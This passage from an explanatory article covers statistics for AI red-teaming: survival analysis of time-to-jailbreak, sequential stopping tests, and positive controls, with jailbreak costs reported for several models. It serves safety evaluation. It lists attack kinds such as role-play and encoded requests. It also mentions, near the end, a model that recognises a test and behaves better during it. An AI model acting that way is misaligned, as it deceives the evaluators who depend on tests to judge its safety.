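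Even if each time came from a single campaign, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the times for two campaigns against equally secure models would differ by a factor of 40 or more only about 5% of the time. They would differ by a factor of four or more 40% of the time, so detecting smaller improvements requires repeated campaigns.

Medical researchers use survival analysis for data of this kind, such as the time until a patient relapses. A campaign that ends without a success is censored, meaning that the developer knows only that success would have taken longer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Breaking Grok 4.5 across all domains cost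 $58, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still unbroken at about $14,000. Recording $14,000 as the cost of breaking those two models would understate it, and leaving them out would discard the two most secure models.

The Kaplan–Meier method counts each censored campaign until it ends. At each success, it multiplies the share still unbroken by the proportion of running campaigns that did not succeed at that time. Suppose five campaigns have a limit of 40 hours. Three succeed, after 3, 8 and 20 hours, one attacker drops out at 10 hours, and one campaign reaches the limit without success. The unbroken share is 4/5 = 80% after the first success, 80% × 3/4 = 60% after the second and 60% × 1/2 = 30% after the third, because only two campaigns were still running at 20 hours. The estimated success rate by 40 hours is therefore 70%. Counting the dropout as a failure would give 60%, and excluding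 it would give 75%.

This works only if dropouts would have done about as well as those who carried on. If people quit because they are making no progress, the method will overstate the success rate.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to AI agents that can use tools. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each harmful task, with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy, and stopped at the first success. The paper summarises each model by adding up the share of tasks broken by the end of the first strategy, by the end of the second, and so on up to the tenth. With a final success rate of 60%, the total is 6.0 if every success comes on the first strategy and 0.6 if every success comes on the tenth.

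They also estimated hazard ratios, which compare the hazard between two conditions. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy works, given that all the earlier ones failed. Compared with English, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio was 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu attacks on Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu attacks on Qwen3-Next. A single ratio assumes that the relative hazard stays constant throughout a campaign. That assumption may be wrong if a new version blocks familiar attacks immediately but is no better against those that take longer to develop.

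Comparing times to a break instead of yes-or-no outcomes can greatly reduce the number of campaigns needed, especially when nearly all campaigns eventually succeed. Suppose the median time to break a model rises from 5 hours to 20, again with a constant chance per hour. Within a 40-hour limit, 99.6% of campaigns would break the old version and 75% the new one. A yes-or-no comparison would need about 25 campaigns per version for 80% power, while the log-rank test, which compares the whole time-to-break curves, would need about ten. With a 10-hour limit, both tests would need about 15.

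### Stopping when the testers choose

Campaigns are expensive, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking an ordinary p-value after every campaign inflates the false-positive rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows testers to stop at any time and to choose each test based on earlier results.

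After each campaign, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio of the alternative hypothesis to the null. The tester multiplies these ratios together and rejects the null if the product ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% false-positive rate.

For example, suppose the null is that campaigns succeed at least 50% of the time and the alternative is that they succeed 10% of the time. A failed campaign multiplies the product by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a successful one by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Five straight failures give 18.9, just short of the threshold, and six give 34.0, so the tester can reject the null after six. If one campaign succeeds along the way, the tester needs eight failures. If the tester had committed in advance to exactly five campaigns, five failures would have been enough (p = 0.03), so the freedom to stop at any time requires one extra campaign here.

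The campaigns need not be independent, as long as each would have at least a 50% chance of success under the null, given everything that happened before it. The next ratio then averages at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1, so the product is never expected to grow, whatever the testers have learned or decided. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and is never expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

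Rejecting this null shows that the chance of success was below 50% for at least some of the campaigns, but not why. A developer who quietly switched to weaker attackers could record six failures and correctly reject the null, so a fixed protocol is still necessary even when the stopping time is flexible.

The same method can compare two versions. The developer recruits attackers in pairs and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair gets the new version. In pairs where only one attacker succeeds, each version has a 50% chance of being the broken one under the null hypothesis of no difference. If the alternative is that the old version breaks in 80% of these pairs, each pair in which the old version breaks multiplies the product by 1.6, and each in which the new version breaks multiplies it by 0.4. If the old version is the one that breaks in seven of these pairs in a row, that is enough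 to reject the null.

Red-teamers may also want to switch between kinds of attack and concentrate on the most promising. In *Demonstration Experiments*, Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026) developed tests for experimenters who choose which treatment or group to sample next and want to show that at least one has an effect above a threshold. If none does, the results have no upward tendency to exploit, so "no sampling strategy can 'win against' the null." For a red team, the treatments could be role-play, encoded requests and long conversations. The tests assume that each option's results follow the same distribution throughout, so they suit a fixed set of attack programs better than a person who keeps improving. They can establish that some kind of attack succeeds more often than the threshold rate, but they do not estimate an average jailbreak rate.

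### Positive controls

Six failed campaigns may mean that the model is secure or that the attackers were unskilled. To tell these apart, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the attackers follow the same protocol against a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. If they cannot break that model either, their failure against the new version is only weak evidence that it is secure.

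A high success rate on the control is not enough, because the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on how often such campaigns fail against safe models. Suppose a type of campaign breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. A campaign is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model (90%) as against an unsafe one (10%). By Kaur's calculation, one such failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless responses on a benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

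If the campaign instead breaks safe models 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a safe model, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than the one failure above. If it breaks both kinds equally often, neither success nor failure is evidence of which kind the developer has. This could happen if the budget is so large that every model eventually breaks. A smaller budget, or an analysis of how long each break takes, would then be more informative.

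The attackers' success rates against the control and against an acceptably safe model are both hard to measure. If they break the control in 9 of 10 campaigns, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for their success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If the true rate were 55%, the attackers would be only about twice as likely to fail against a safe model as against the control, rather than nine times as likely. The rate against a safe model is even harder to measure, because the developer first has to know that a model is acceptably safe. Kaur adds that a model which recognises a test and behaves better during it would make the attackers seem better at telling safe models from unsafe ones than they are.

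### Better attackers and new methods

None of these designs covers attackers who are better than the ones the developer hired. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their filters, participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. FAR.AI calls its result for the two unbroken models "not a certificate of safety". Its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

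Sequential tests have the same limit. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model has no serious weakness from the claim that a particular auditor will not find one. They prove that passing the audit supports the first claim only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. In their simulations, less capable testing strategies often passed models that the researchers had deliberately given a weakness.

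A sample of campaigns also cannot include methods that nobody has invented. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the developer has to rerun the campaigns with attackers who all know the new method from the start.
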